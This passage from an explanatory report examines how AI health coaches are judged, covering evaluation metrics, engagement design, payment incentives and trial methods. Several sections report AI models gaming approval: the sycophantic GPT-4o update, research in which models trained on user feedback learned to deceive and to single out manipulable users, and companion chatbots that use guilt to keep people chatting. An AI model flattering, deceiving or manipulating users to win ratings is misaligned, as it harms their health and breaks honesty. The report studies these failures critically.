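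| Quality of data analysis plans (data science agent) | 75.6%, against 53.7% | Analyze data well that don't matter to the user |
| Rankings by 31 users on six coaching skills | Preferred on five, in 61% to 71% of cases | Sound attentive and specific |
| Working alliance, a questionnaire about the bond with a helper and agreement on goals, as rated by three experts | 8.5 points higher | Be warm and accept whatever goal the user names |
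| Conversations that reached a natural end | 83.9%, against 74.2% | Wrap up sooner |
| Quality of recommendations, as ranked by three experts | Preferred in 53.8% of cases | Give conventional advice in good form |
| Best of three systems, according to 20 lay readers | 48.7% of first places | Read well on the page |
| Best response quality of three systems, according to five experts | 80.0% of first places | Follow professional technique |

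The exam questions and analysis plans measure competence, which a coach needs, and the others measure how a conversation seemed to a participant or reader, but none of them measures health.

Some of the results are also weaker than the percentages suggest. With 31 users, the difference in natural endings is 26 conversations to 23, which the paper treats as a sign of higher engagement. Experts favored the coach agent in 64.5% to 72.0% of comparisons on the six skills, but were almost evenly split on the quality of its recommendations. The design seems to have improved the coach's conversational skills more than its advice.

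Users and experts also disagreed about user empowerment, which covers building trust and letting people work out their own approach. Users preferred the coach agent on this measure 48.4% of the time, and experts 69.9%. A team that relied only on users' preferences would have seen no reason to keep the part of the design meant to empower them.

In the test of the full system, another Gemini model played the users. It simulated 50 people, using real participants' data and background stories written with doctors, and ended each conversation when it judged that the simulated user's needs had been met. The readers and experts then compared the transcripts. Nobody acted on the advice, so the test could not measure its effect on health. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied long-term effects on behavior.

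Ratings can shape a coach without any learning algorithm. In the paper, both users and experts scored plain Gemini higher than the coach agent on measuring progress, so the team rewrote the agent's instructions to give more weight to tracking progress. That change was probably good for users, but a low score for friendliness could also have prompted a rewrite.

The objective that best fits all this is to hold conversations that users and professional coaches judge to be good. That is a better target than app opens, because professionals know something about what helps people change. But a coach could meet it every time without improving anyone's health.

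### The coach in the Google Health app

Heydari and colleagues state that their prototype does not represent any Google product, so its scores are not evidence about the coach that Google sells. The two do look alike from the outside, as Patel and Thng describe a product with a conversational agent that directs the others, a data science agent, and expert agents for domains such as fitness.

Google opened a preview of its health coach to some Fitbit subscribers in the United States in October 2025. *A new era for your wellness* (Helgren, 2026) announced that the Fitbit app would become the Google Health app from May 19, 2026. Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026) reports that the coach left its preview at the same time. The coach comments on the user's data on the app's opening screen, suggests workouts for a weekly plan, explains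 sleep patterns and, in the United States, summarizes medical records the user has chosen to add. Users can also log things by telling the coach about them. The subscription that includes the coach costs $9.99 a month, according to TechRepublic's *Google Rebrands Fitbit App as ‘Google Health’ in Major AI Wellness Push*. Google states in its small print that the coach is "not intended for medical purposes".

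Google judges the coach on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization (SHARP). Specialists in fields such as sleep and cardiology rate some of the answers, and autoraters rate more. Checking safety and accuracy should rule out much harmful advice. But raters can judge all five qualities from a single answer, and hundreds of good answers can add up to a bad result. If someone asks every evening whether to go for a walk, each reply can be safe, accurate and personal while the person slowly loses the habit of deciding alone.

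Patel and Thng add that the framework "also incorporates the coach's real-world performance", which helps the company decide what to improve, but they don't define performance. The coach's objective may be fairly close to health if performance means that users sleep better or get fitter, but it is approval or engagement if performance means that users tap the thumbs-up, come back the next day or renew. Asking Google how it defines performance would probably tell an outsider more about this coach than any other question.

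### Which complaints are evidence

Users have complained publicly about the coach since the summer. In *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*, Stinson (2026) reports that the coach puts off even devoted users of Google's newest tracker.

Many of the complaints are about errors. TechRadar's *‘All of these states are made up’* reports that the coach invents things, and its *‘It is full of incorrect nutrition facts’* reports food-tracking mistakes that led some people to switch apps. Invented facts serve no obvious objective, since they help neither the user's health nor Google's subscriptions. If the coach overstates and understates progress equally often, it is merely unreliable, but if it nearly always overstates progress, something in its training or instructions may favor good news. Testing this would require collecting the errors and counting how many overstate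 progress and how many understate it.

We can learn more about design from the complaint in TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'*. A remark about a finished walk can't change that walk, though it might encourage the next one. If the coach comments whether or not it has anything useful to say, its designers probably decided that it should speak up unasked, and Patel and Thng do call it "proactive". We still can't identify the objective from this, because a team that believes frequent feedback builds habits and a team that counts app opens could both build a coach that comments this often.

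The suggestion to get rid of a dog that Blake reports is the closest to evidence about an objective. A coach whose instructions and tools all concern fitness might well treat the rest of a person's life as an obstacle to fitness. But language models also sometimes give strange advice for no systematic reason, and one exchange isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would be to describe many users with different commitments, such as a small child, a night shift or a choir, and see whether the coach regularly puts the training plan ahead of the commitment.

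Other complaints concern control. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, found the app much improved since its launch but objected that its AI remembers too much and gives users too little say over their data. A long memory can help a coach tailor both its advice and its flattery to the user.

Google has since let users hide the coach, and Persaud explains how to switch it off. A company interested only in how much people use the coach probably would not have added that option, but Google may have done so because it thought annoyed subscribers were more likely to cancel.

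Public complaints can't show how common a problem is, because satisfied users rarely write in. For the same reason, complaints are least likely to reveal a coach that pleases its users too much.

### What training on approval can do

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth or of their interests. The best-known case in a product began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

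In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had happened. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

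A health coach could go wrong in the same way. For example, a man might tell his coach that he plans to fast for five days to fix his sleep. He might give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic reply with a day-by-day schedule, but leave no rating on a reply that questions the idea. If the company trains the coach on those ratings, the coach will write more such schedules.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained fairly small language models using simulated users' approval as the reward, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and advice about harmful habits. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive when that brought better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone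 else. Adding safety training and having another model filter out bad answers both helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

These experiments used artificial users and gave approval far more weight than a careful developer would. The GPT-4o update was a milder case, but it happened in a real product less than six months later. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Newer models may flatter less, but if people prefer flattery when they get it, developers can't rely on their ratings to prevent it.

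The 2% result matters most for health coaching. A coach might be sensible with nearly everyone and still encourage someone with an eating disorder to eat less, because that person welcomes the encouragement. This would hardly change an average satisfaction score, so a coach needs separate tests on users like that. Google asks users of its coach for feedback in the app, but Patel and Thng don't state whether the company trains the model on it.

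### A health number for the coach to lower

One way to reduce the influence of approval is to give the coach a target made from the user's measurements. In November 2026, Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced such a system. Its target is an index called Coachable Health Age, which expresses a person's wearable data as an age. A forecasting model estimates how that age would change if the person behaved differently, and a search picks behavior changes with a good predicted improvement for the effort. A language model then writes the plan.

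The index starts from hazard ratios in published studies. A hazard ratio compares how fast people with a certain measurement develop a disease with how fast a reference group does, so 1.10 means a 10% higher rate. The formula is

Health Age = actual age + 10 × the sum of (weight × ln(hazard ratio))

The factor of 10 comes from the rule of thumb that the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. The weights reduce double counting, since people who walk a lot also tend to have a lower resting heart rate. The core version uses four measurements. One is Active Zone Minutes, Fitbit's count of exercise, in which vigorous minutes count double. This invented example applies the published formula to a 50-year-old woman:

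| Measurement | Her value | Hazard ratio | Weight | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | 70 beats a minute | 1.08 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Steps | 5,000 a day | 1.47 | 0.48 | 1.83 |
| Sleep | 5.5 hours a night | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Active Zone Minutes | 100 a week | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |

Her Health Age is about 53.2. This number is only loosely in years, because the hazard ratios are for diabetes, heart failure and other cardiovascular disease, while the factor of 10 is for death.

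The index is a reasonably good marker of risk. Lee and colleagues followed 14,663 Fitbit users who had no high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease at the start. Each year by which Health Age exceeded actual age was associated with about a 2% higher rate of developing one of these conditions, after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index. Each additional year of actual age was associated with about the same increase.

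The Health Age index adds little to what a doctor already knows, though. A prediction from age, sex and body mass index alone gives the higher risk to whichever of two people falls ill first 64.9% of the time, and adding Health Age raises this to 65.4%. The index also correlates at 0.51 with a standard heart-health score, but two of that score's seven parts use the same exercise and sleep data. Its correlation with a metabolic score that shares none of its inputs is 0.36.

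### Forecasting the user under different behavior

The forecasting model, SensorWM, was trained on weekly Fitbit data from 96,957 people. It treats steps, sleep and minutes of cardio exercise as actions, which a person can choose. Everything else, including resting heart rate and breathing rate, is the person's state, which the model compresses into 128 numbers. To predict the next week, the model transforms the change between the last two weeks, depending on the current state and the chosen actions, and adds the result to the current state. It then repeats this step from its own prediction until it reaches week 12.

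The system runs the model twice from the same history, once with the person's present habits and once with, say, 2,000 more steps a day. It turns each forecast into a Health Age, and the difference between the two is the projected benefit.

The search tries many combinations of steps, sleep and exercise and gives each a score:

score = projected fall in Health Age / (1 + effort)

The system calculates effort by dividing each proposed change by the person's usual variation in that behavior (the standard deviation), squaring the result and adding up the three squares. Suppose the woman's steps have a standard deviation of 1,500, and consider only the direct effect of steps, which lowers the index by 0.61 years per 1,000 steps up to 9,000 a day. Adding 1,500 steps lowers the index by 0.92 years, with an effort of 1 and a score of 0.46. Adding 3,000 doubles the fall but raises the effort to 4,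 so the score drops to 0.37. Adding 750 also gives a score of 0.37.

When the benefit grows linearly like this, the score is always highest at exactly one standard deviation, so the size of the request depends on how much the person's activity has varied and not on their need. Someone who walks 3,000 steps almost every day would get a small request, while someone who swings between 3,000 and 11,000 would get a large one. This is a sensible guess about what people will manage, but it gives the smallest requests to the steady, inactive people who might gain most.

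The system drops options with a predicted gain of less than 0.1 years and passes up to three of the rest to Gemini, one centered on sleep, one on movement and one on both. Gemini's instructions forbid it to set a resting heart rate or a Health Age as a goal, so it has to recommend things the person can do. An outsider can read most of the objective from a formula, which is unusual for a language-model coach, but the formula doesn't cover the last step, in which Gemini turns the options into 500 to 700 words of advice.

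### How much of the improvement is built in

Suppose the woman follows a plan of 8,000 steps a day and six hours of sleep a night. Her Health Age falls by 2.6 years even if her heart rate, weight and blood pressure stay the same, because steps and sleep are actions in the plan and also parts of the score. Active Zone Minutes come almost directly from exercise, the third action. Only resting heart rate depends on how her body responds, and in her case it could contribute at most 0.54 years.

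A fair defense of this design is that the index's credit for steps summarizes real evidence that people who walk more get less diabetes. If walking causes the difference, she has probably lowered her risk. But even then, "this plan will take 2.6 years off your Health Age" mostly restates the plan in other units rather than making a prediction about her body that could turn out to be wrong.

Unlike PEARL's reward, the index gives no extra credit for steps above 9,000 a day, but the search partly undoes this protection. Lee and colleagues set no upper limit on the steps it could propose, because more steps could still improve the forecast for heart rate and exercise minutes. As a result, some plans recommended even more walking to people who already walked more than 10,000 steps a day and slept too little. The index probably contributed, because it scores six hours of sleep no lower than eight.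 This group averaged 6.2 hours, so sleeping longer could directly add almost nothing to their scores.

The forecasts have a different weakness because they are based on observing people who chose their own behavior. In a week with flu, a person walks less and has a higher resting heart rate. A model trained on many such weeks will learn that fewer steps go with a faster heart rate, although the illness caused both, and it may then overestimate the benefit of walking. Lee and colleagues name illness, diet, medication and stress as possible causes of such errors, and they describe the forecasts as associations. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates from recorded data how a different decision rule would have done, would have the same problem.

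SensorWM's accuracy doesn't answer this objection. The model's predictions explained 88% of the variation in resting heart rate, compared with 71% for repeating the last known value. But in that test the model received the steps, sleep and exercise that people went on to record, so the test can't show what would have happened if they had done something else.

Because the published equation transforms the latest weekly change, the benefit it forecasts from walking more depends partly on how the person's readings happened to move over the past two weeks, and much of that movement may be noise. If those two weeks were identical, the equation would forecast no change in heart rate, whatever the person did next. That exact case won't arise, because real weeks always differ a little.

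### What the coaches and clinicians judged

To test the plans, Lee and colleagues had the same language model write two plans for each of 49 people, using their past records. One drew on Health Age and the forecasts, and the other only on the person's wearable history. Five certified lifestyle coaches compared the pairs without being told which was which. They preferred the plan with forecasts in 71.4% of 245 comparisons, and in 71.0% they thought it was more likely to be followed long term.

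All five coaches leaned toward the same kind of plan, but their preference is less clearly related to health. The widest gap was on whether a plan contrasted the benefits of change with carrying on as before. On this, 73.5% of the plans with forecasts passed, compared with 5.7% of the others, which had no forecast to make the contrast with. A plan that mentions a Health Age is also easy to recognize, however it is labeled. The coaches may have been responding to a persuasive number. Some clinicians doubted the numbers and thought the falls in Health Age projected for some high-risk people, four to five years in 12 weeks, were too optimistic. The five clinicians judged the exercise intensity safe in nearly all plans of both kinds, and the two kinds were about equally accurate in their claims about the body.

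An autorater preferred the version with forecasts in 98.2% of 2,613 pairs of plans, a much higher rate than among the coaches. The autorater was Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same model that had written the plans, and it was instructed to accept clearly presented projections as legitimate. A team that used only the autorater to choose between versions would have seen a nearly unanimous preference, even though human coaches disagreed in more than a quarter of cases.

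No user has followed one of these plans prospectively. The coaches' view of which plan people would stick to is also a forecast, and nobody knows whether users' resting heart rates would change as SensorWM predicts. Lee and colleagues want to follow users next, measuring their habits and Health Age, and later run randomized trials. If the first study measures only those two things, it will show an improvement as soon as people walk more. To find out whether the plans do anything else, the researchers would need to measure something outside the index, such as blood pressure or blood sugar.

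## Judging engagement features and the business behind them

A coach's advice usually reaches people through an app full of notifications, scores and badges. These features affect how often people come back, and the company that chooses them has its own reasons for wanting people to return. An outsider can see most of the features by using the app for a month or two, and can often learn from public documents how the company makes money.

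### How persuasive features work

B. J. Fogg, who founded a laboratory at Stanford to study persuasive technology, defined it in *Persuasive Technology* (2003) as computer systems designed to change what people think or do without coercion or deception. In *A Behavior Model for Persuasive Design* (2009), he argued that people act when three things coincide: they want to act, they find it easy enough, and something triggers them. He later called the trigger a prompt. A phone that buzzes at noon may get a woman out for a walk if she wants one and has twenty free minutes, but not if she is in a meeting.

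The same model applies to opening an app. Tapping a notification takes a second and a walk takes twenty minutes, so a prompt will produce taps much more readily than walks. A team that tracks only taps could raise its tap rate for months without getting anyone to walk more.

A notification helps when it reaches someone who has forgotten to do something, such as take a pill, and can do it now. "Your weekly summary is ready" only prompts the user to open the app. Anyone can tell what action a notification is meant to prompt by reading it, but finding out whether it changes behavior requires a trial.

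A streak counts the consecutive days on which someone has done something. It gives people a reason to repeat a behavior on a dull day, which can help while a habit is forming. In seven studies reported in *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2023) found that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an intact streak than when it showed a broken one, regardless of what they had actually done before. A streak broken by the flu could therefore make it harder to start again. If opening the app is enough to extend the streak, a person with a 200-day streak has a reason to keep using the app that has nothing to do with health.

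Badges can divide a distant goal into smaller ones, such as a first five-kilometer walk. An app can also award them for filling out a profile or inviting friends, and users lose their badges if they leave.

A sleep or recovery score combines many readings into one number. This can help someone who would otherwise train hard after three bad nights. It also gives people a reason to check the app every morning, because the number keeps changing, even when the only cause is measurement noise.

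Leaderboards and team challenges rely on social comparison, and there is good evidence that they can increase physical activity. In the STEP UP trial, Mitesh Patel, Dylan Small and colleagues (2019) randomized 602 overweight or obese employees of a consulting firm to a control group or one of three games. Players started each week with 70 points and lost 10 for every day they missed their step goal. Over 24 weeks, people who competed on a leaderboard increased their daily steps by 920 more than the control group did, compared with 689 for the game built on family support and 637 for the one built on teamwork. In the 12 weeks after the games ended, only the leaderboard group kept a statistically significant advantage over the control group, averaging 569 more steps a day. These are averages, and a leaderboard may discourage whoever is always last. It can also keep people in an app they no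 longer need because their friends are there.

Variable rewards arrive unpredictably. B. F. Skinner showed in animal experiments that a behavior fades more slowly after rewards stop if they had been unpredictable, and slot machines rely on the same effect. A health program could use it by entering everyone who meets a step goal in a daily prize draw. In a coaching app, the reward may be the coach's comments. A user may open every comment even if only one in ten contains a real insight about their sleep.

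### Why a coach needs people to come back

A coaching agent can't help people who stop using it, and dropout is the field's most common failure. Most people who enroll in digital health programs stop using them after the first few weeks, according to *Predicting Disengagement to Better Support Outcomes in a Web-Based Weight Loss Program*. A team that refused on principle to use prompts or streaks would probably lose many people before its advice had time to work. The STEP UP results also show that game features can increase walking, not just app use.

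Many users want the pressure that engagement features create. Someone may buy a tracker in January because they expect their resolve to fail by March, and joining a challenge is a way to commit themselves in advance. Years of steady use could also be what a person with high blood pressure needs, because they may have to take tablets and check their readings for decades.

People who use a program more also tend to do better. *The Effectiveness of Technology-Based Strategies to Promote Engagement With Digital Interventions* cites a randomized trial of a quit-smoking program in which more log-ins were associated with higher odds of quitting (an odds ratio of 1.19). But participants chose how often to log in, so this is only a correlation, even though the trial was randomized. People who were succeeding for other reasons may have credited the program and kept using it.

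Heavy use can be a bad sign. *Using an Analysis of Behavior Change to Inform Effective Digital Intervention Design* points out that many log-ins may mean that people find a program hard to use. *Engaging Users in the Behavior Change Process* cites research in which infrequent use worked as well as frequent use.

### Enough use and no more

In *Understanding and Promoting Effective Engagement With Digital Behavior Change Interventions*, Yardley, Spring and colleagues (2016) define effective engagement as enough engagement to achieve the intended outcomes. According to *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change*, one thorough period of use may be enough for some people to learn a skill or start a habit, while others need brief prompts for years. It recommends measuring how much use each program requires and for whom.

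A team could do this by varying the pressure and measuring the behavior separately. In an invented example, a walking app randomly assigns 3,000 new users to one, three or seven prompts a week and checks on them after six months:

| Prompts a week | App visits a month | Share who walk at least 150 minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 31% |
| 3 | 11 | 40% |
| 7 | 24 | 40% |

Increasing the prompts from one to three raised both use and walking. Seven prompts more than doubled use compared with three, but no more people walked, so the 13 additional visits helped only retention. A team that counted visits would choose seven prompts. The team could then stop the prompts for a random half of the regular walkers to see whether they still need them. A reward based on app opens, like the one in LowSalt4Life 2, doesn't measure whether someone has learned to manage without the app.

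The definition's weak point is that somebody has to decide what the intended outcome is. If a company chooses "checking in with your body every day", almost any amount of use counts as effective.

### What the pressure can cost

Measuring an activity can make it less enjoyable. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), Jordan Etkin reports six experiments on activities such as walking, reading and coloring. People who could see their output tended to do more but enjoyed it less, and enjoying it less could make them less inclined to continue. The experiments were short and used activities that people often do for pleasure, so the results may not apply to a cardiac patient who has never liked exercise.

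Trackers can also put pressure on people when their design assumes that users always want to improve, because a missed goal may then look like a personal failure. *Give and Take* (Loerakker, Stefanidi and colleagues, 2025) notes that this assumption is common and mentions one possible remedy, which is to make maintaining health the default goal.

Loerakker and colleagues studied WHOOP Coach, a chat feature based on GPT-4 in a subscription fitness tracker. Thirty-six people each spent one week with the coach and one week without it, in random order. One theme of the analysis was the coach's focus on performance. The evidence came from interviews, diaries and chat logs, so it shows how people experienced the coach but not how often pressure to perform does harm. The researchers supplied the accounts, so no participant had to decide whether to keep paying.

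A language-model coach can make people feel guilty in conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how companion chatbots answer users who say goodbye. Several popular apps often replied with guilt or hinted at something the user was about to miss, and in experiments such replies kept people chatting longer. One app in the sample, built for mental wellness, did neither. Companion apps are not health coaches, but users can easily try a similar test by telling their coach that they are taking a month off and reading its answer.

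Deceptive design, also called dark patterns, tricks people or wears them down until they make choices they would not otherwise make. A free trial might turn into a yearly plan without a clear warning, or the button for refusing notifications might read "No, I don't care about my health". In 2022 the weight-loss company Noom agreed to pay $56 million in cash and provide $6 million in subscription credits to settle a class action over automatic renewals and difficult cancellation. Some laws forbid such practices, but users can recognize many of them without knowing the law.

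Sleep scores can worry people who sleep adequately. In *Orthosomnia*, Baron, Abbott and colleagues (2017) coined the title word for an unhealthy pursuit of perfect sleep data. They described three patients. One was not reassured when a laboratory test recorded deep sleep, because the result contradicted her tracker's data. Three cases can't show how common the problem is, or whether the trackers caused the worry.

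There is experimental evidence that sleep feedback itself can affect how people feel. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia* (2018), Gavriloff and colleagues gave people with insomnia false reports of either a good or a bad night, assigned at random. Those who received a bad report felt sleepier and in a worse mood that day. The study shows that feedback can cause these effects over a single day in people who already sleep badly, but not that it causes lasting anxiety in ordinary users. It is still a reason to be cautious about a score that may be wrong.

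The evidence on disordered eating is mixed:

- Simpson and Mazzeo (2017), in *Calorie counting and fitness tracking technology*, surveyed 493 college students. Those who used calorie trackers reported more concern about eating and more dietary restraint, and fitness tracking was also associated with symptoms of eating disorders. This is a correlation at one point in time, and people preoccupied with food may simply be more likely to use trackers.
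- Levinson, Fewell and Brosof (2017), in *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders*, asked 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder about the app. About three-quarters had used it, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. These are the patients' own judgments, made in hindsight and without a comparison group.
- Hahn and colleagues (2021) randomized 200 undergraduate women at low risk of an eating disorder to use a calorie-counting app for about a month or not to use one. The app had no detectable effect on their eating disorder risk.

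These results are compatible if calorie tracking does little harm to most people but can harm those already at risk, whom the trial excluded. A coach should therefore ask about eating disorders before it sets a calorie target.

### What the company is paid for

Whether a company would gain from misusing these features depends partly on who pays it and for what. The table shows what each kind of payment encourages if nothing counteracts it.

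| Source of money | What increases revenue | What happens when a user builds a lasting habit and stops using the app |
|---|---|---|
| User's subscription | Renewals | Revenue ends at the next renewal |
| Device sale | New and replacement devices | Little changes until the user would have bought another |
| Employer or insurer pays for enrollment | More sign-ups | Little changes if the fee came at the start |
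| Employer or insurer pays for activity | More people active enough to bill | Revenue ends once the person no longer counts as active |
| Payer rewards results | More people who meet the target | The company can still earn the payment if it gets the final measurement |

Companies with shares on a US stock exchange publish an annual report called a Form 10-K, which anyone can read online. The report is useful for finding out how the company earns revenue and how it defines a "member" or "active user". Its list of risks is also useful, because the company has to warn investors about anything that could seriously reduce its income.

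Omada Health's *Form 10-K* for 2025 describes how the company charges for its health programs. Omada sells employers and insurers programs for diabetes, high blood pressure and weight, which include human coaches and an AI agent that helps with nutrition. Its older contracts could include monthly fees based on outcomes or milestones, while its latest pricing is generally based on activity. In most cases Omada can bill for a member who has completed three activities in the past three or six months. Activities include logging in, sending a message and recording a weight.

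With a six-month period, three log-ins in one week can keep someone billable for about half a year, so six well-spaced log-ins could cover a year. Omada therefore has little reason to encourage compulsive use, since it earns no more from the hundredth log-in than from the third. But it has a reason to keep people from leaving entirely. It will soon be unable to bill for someone who has lost weight, learned to keep it off and stopped logging in, just as it would for someone who gave up.

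Other contract terms give Omada Health a financial reason to improve members' health. It may have to repay part of its fees if it misses targets for engagement, clinical outcomes or savings. How much this offsets the activity rule depends on how much money is at risk for each kind of target, which an employer can check in its own contract.

The company also reports that more than 55% of members in these programs were still engaged in their twelfth month. A single interaction during the month counts as engagement, so the figure doesn't show that most people were still following the program. In a study of 965 members taking GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, those who stayed on the drug for a year and regularly used Omada's program lost 16.3% of their weight, compared with 11.9% in other real-world evidence. That comparison is also a correlation, because people who are losing weight have more reason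 to keep using both the drug and the program.

Two intermediaries, both affiliates of the insurance group Cigna, accounted for 65% of Omada's revenue in 2025, so satisfying them matters at least as much as satisfying any group of members. Omada attributes $82.0 million of its $83.3 million growth in services revenue to having more members.

Hinge Health sells exercise therapy for joint and muscle pain, mainly to employers. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) defines a "member" as someone who has used the platform and whose engagement the company has billed or can bill. That definition ties billing to use but doesn't specify whether the bill grows with each session. If it does, Hinge has more reason than Omada to encourage extra sessions. Those sessions may be what someone with back pain needs, at least until they recover. The company warns investors that it may fail to meet its performance guarantees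 and that it may fail to retain members. Helping someone recover reduces the first risk but may increase the second.

Filings are less useful for a company with many products. Google's parent, Alphabet, reports subscriptions together with platforms and devices, so investors can't see what the health coach earns. For such companies, and for private ones, the pricing page and cancellation terms are the best public evidence. An employer can also ask the vendor which events trigger a charge for a person.

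### Paying for results

The obvious remedy is to pay for better health, which many purchasers already try to do. *Employers increasingly tie digital health payments to outcomes, PHTI survey finds* (Gleeson, 2026) reports on a survey of 321 people who buy digital health products for employers, health plans and health systems, in which most employers and health plans tied payments to clinical and financial outcomes. But such a contract can still pay mainly for activity, as Omada's terms show.

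The largest public test is ACCESS, a program of Medicare, the US public insurance for older people and some disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is testing whether paying for outcomes can lower spending while maintaining or improving care, as its *Request for Applications* explains. The test began on July 5, 2026 and will run for ten years, according to the *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. TechTarget reports that CMS selected more than 150 organizations, including Withings Medical Group.

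CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the terms through December 31, 2027. An organization can receive up to $360 in the first year and $180 in a follow-on year for a patient in the track for early heart, kidney and metabolic risk. Medicare's share of the $360 is $288, and the patient owes the rest unless the organization waives it. Medicare pays $24 a month until it has paid $144, then withholds the other $144 until the results are known. An organization can earn the full amount if at least half of its patients complete the year and meet all their required targets.

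The blood pressure target is a systolic reading (the upper number) below 130, or a drop of at least 15 points. Patients meet the weight target if they lose 5% of their weight, or if their body mass index ends below 30 and they have gained no more than 5%. Patients with prediabetes or high cholesterol have further targets.

These measures are far closer to health than log-ins. An organization can't meet them just by getting people to open an app, and the lower follow-on rate reduces the reward for keeping a patient who is already doing well. Patients who quit or lose contact count as failures, so preventing dropout serves both the organization and the patient.

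But each target is a new proxy. Consider two invented patients, looking only at blood pressure:

| Patient | Start | End | Change | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 132 | 129 | −3 | Yes |
| Ben | 170 | 156 | −14 | No |

Ben's improvement probably prevents more illness, but only Ana counts as a success. Ben would also fail if he lowered his blood pressure to 150 but lost 4% of his weight instead of the required 5%. Once half the patients have succeeded, one more success doesn't increase the payment. An organization that considered only the payment would focus on patients close to their targets and neglect those unlikely to meet all of them.

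CMS anticipated part of this problem. It judges improvement from each patient's starting point, which makes it less costly for companies to accept people who are far from the ideal values. It also plans to publish results adjusted for patients' risk, and a good public record could be worth more to a company than the payment CMS withholds.

An organization can also meet the target without a lasting improvement in health. In the heart, kidney and metabolic tracks, organizations can report final results up to 90 days before the year ends, and a later decline doesn't cancel an early success. Suppose a woman weighs 100 kilograms, with a body mass index of 35. A crash diet gets her to 95 kilograms by day 275, the organization reports success, and by day 365 she is back at 100. She still counts as having met the weight target, and the payment rule doesn't penalize the regain. CMS continues to collect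 measurements for monitoring and audits, which may discourage organizations from planning this.

Meeting a target also doesn't show that the coaching worked. A patient's blood pressure may fall because a doctor prescribed a new tablet. Readings also vary from day to day, so patients who enroll after an unusually high one will tend to have lower readings later, even without treatment.

The ACCESS targets could influence many more products. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that CMS will add chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorder and tobacco cessation that year. Officials also want other insurers to adopt similar arrangements, according to Landi (2026) in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*.

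### Questions that separate support from retention

A user or purchaser can put these questions to a company and check many of the answers in the app:

- **Do prompts taper once a habit holds?** Count the messages in a user's first month and again after two months of regular walking. Someone who depends on medicine reminders may need them indefinitely, but a steady walker probably doesn't need the same daily push.
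- **What keeps a streak alive?** Walking is a better answer than opening the app. The streak should also survive illness and planned rest days.
- **What happens when the user reaches the goal?** Tell the coach that you have reached it and want to stay where you are. A supportive coach can help with maintenance or suggest checking in less often, while a coach that always proposes a harder goal may be serving retention.
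- **Can people turn off the numbers?** They should be able to hide calories, weight, sleep scores and rankings without losing the rest of the coaching.
- **Is leaving easy?** Compare the steps needed to cancel with the steps needed to subscribe, and see whether users can take their data with them. Look for guilt or last-minute discounts on the way out.
- **What does "active" mean, and who pays when someone is active?** Ask for the definition in the contract, and for the share of fees that depends on activity and the share that depends on health.
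- **Has the company ever dropped a feature that increased use?** Ask for an example, with the health or behavior data that led to the decision. A company that has never given up any use for the sake of health may not have been measuring health when it chose its features.

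## Testing whether a single message changes behavior

To find out whether a message changes behavior, a team has to randomly choose when to send it and when to withhold it, then compare what people do after each. If an app instead sends walking tips only when people are free, it will record more walking after its tips than at other times, even if nobody reads them.

A micro-randomized trial makes this comparison by randomizing each participant again at every decision point, often hundreds of times. It compares participants both with one another and with themselves at other moments, so a few dozen can sometimes be enough. PEARL's message groups can't provide this comparison because everyone in them got a message every day.

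### Setting up the trial

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes the choices a team has to make, using the walking app HeartSteps as its main example. The team first chooses the decision points. HeartSteps' designers initially planned one for every waking minute. But earlier data on working adults showed that step counts varied most around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner, which suggested that people had the most room to walk more at those times. The designers settled on five a day, at times each participant picked.

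Later HeartSteps trials tested messages urging people to stand up, stretch or move around, and used far more decision points. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision point every five minutes, or 144 a day.

The team also has to define when a person is available, meaning when a message would be safe and sensible. The first HeartSteps app sent no suggestion if the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving, if the person was already walking, or if they had switched suggestions off for a few hours. In the later trials, people were unavailable if they had taken more than 2,000 steps in the past two hours, had received any notification in the past hour, had asked not to be disturbed, or had a watch that wasn't sending data. Available people could get a message only if they had taken fewer than 150 steps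 in the past 40 minutes.

Together these rules excluded 87.7% of about 1.36 million decision times. A trial's result applies only to the moments that remain, so it helps to know how many did and whether the team recorded why someone was unavailable. Meng and colleagues had only a yes or no on availability for each decision time, so they couldn't tell whether someone had left their watch on a dresser or had just received another message.

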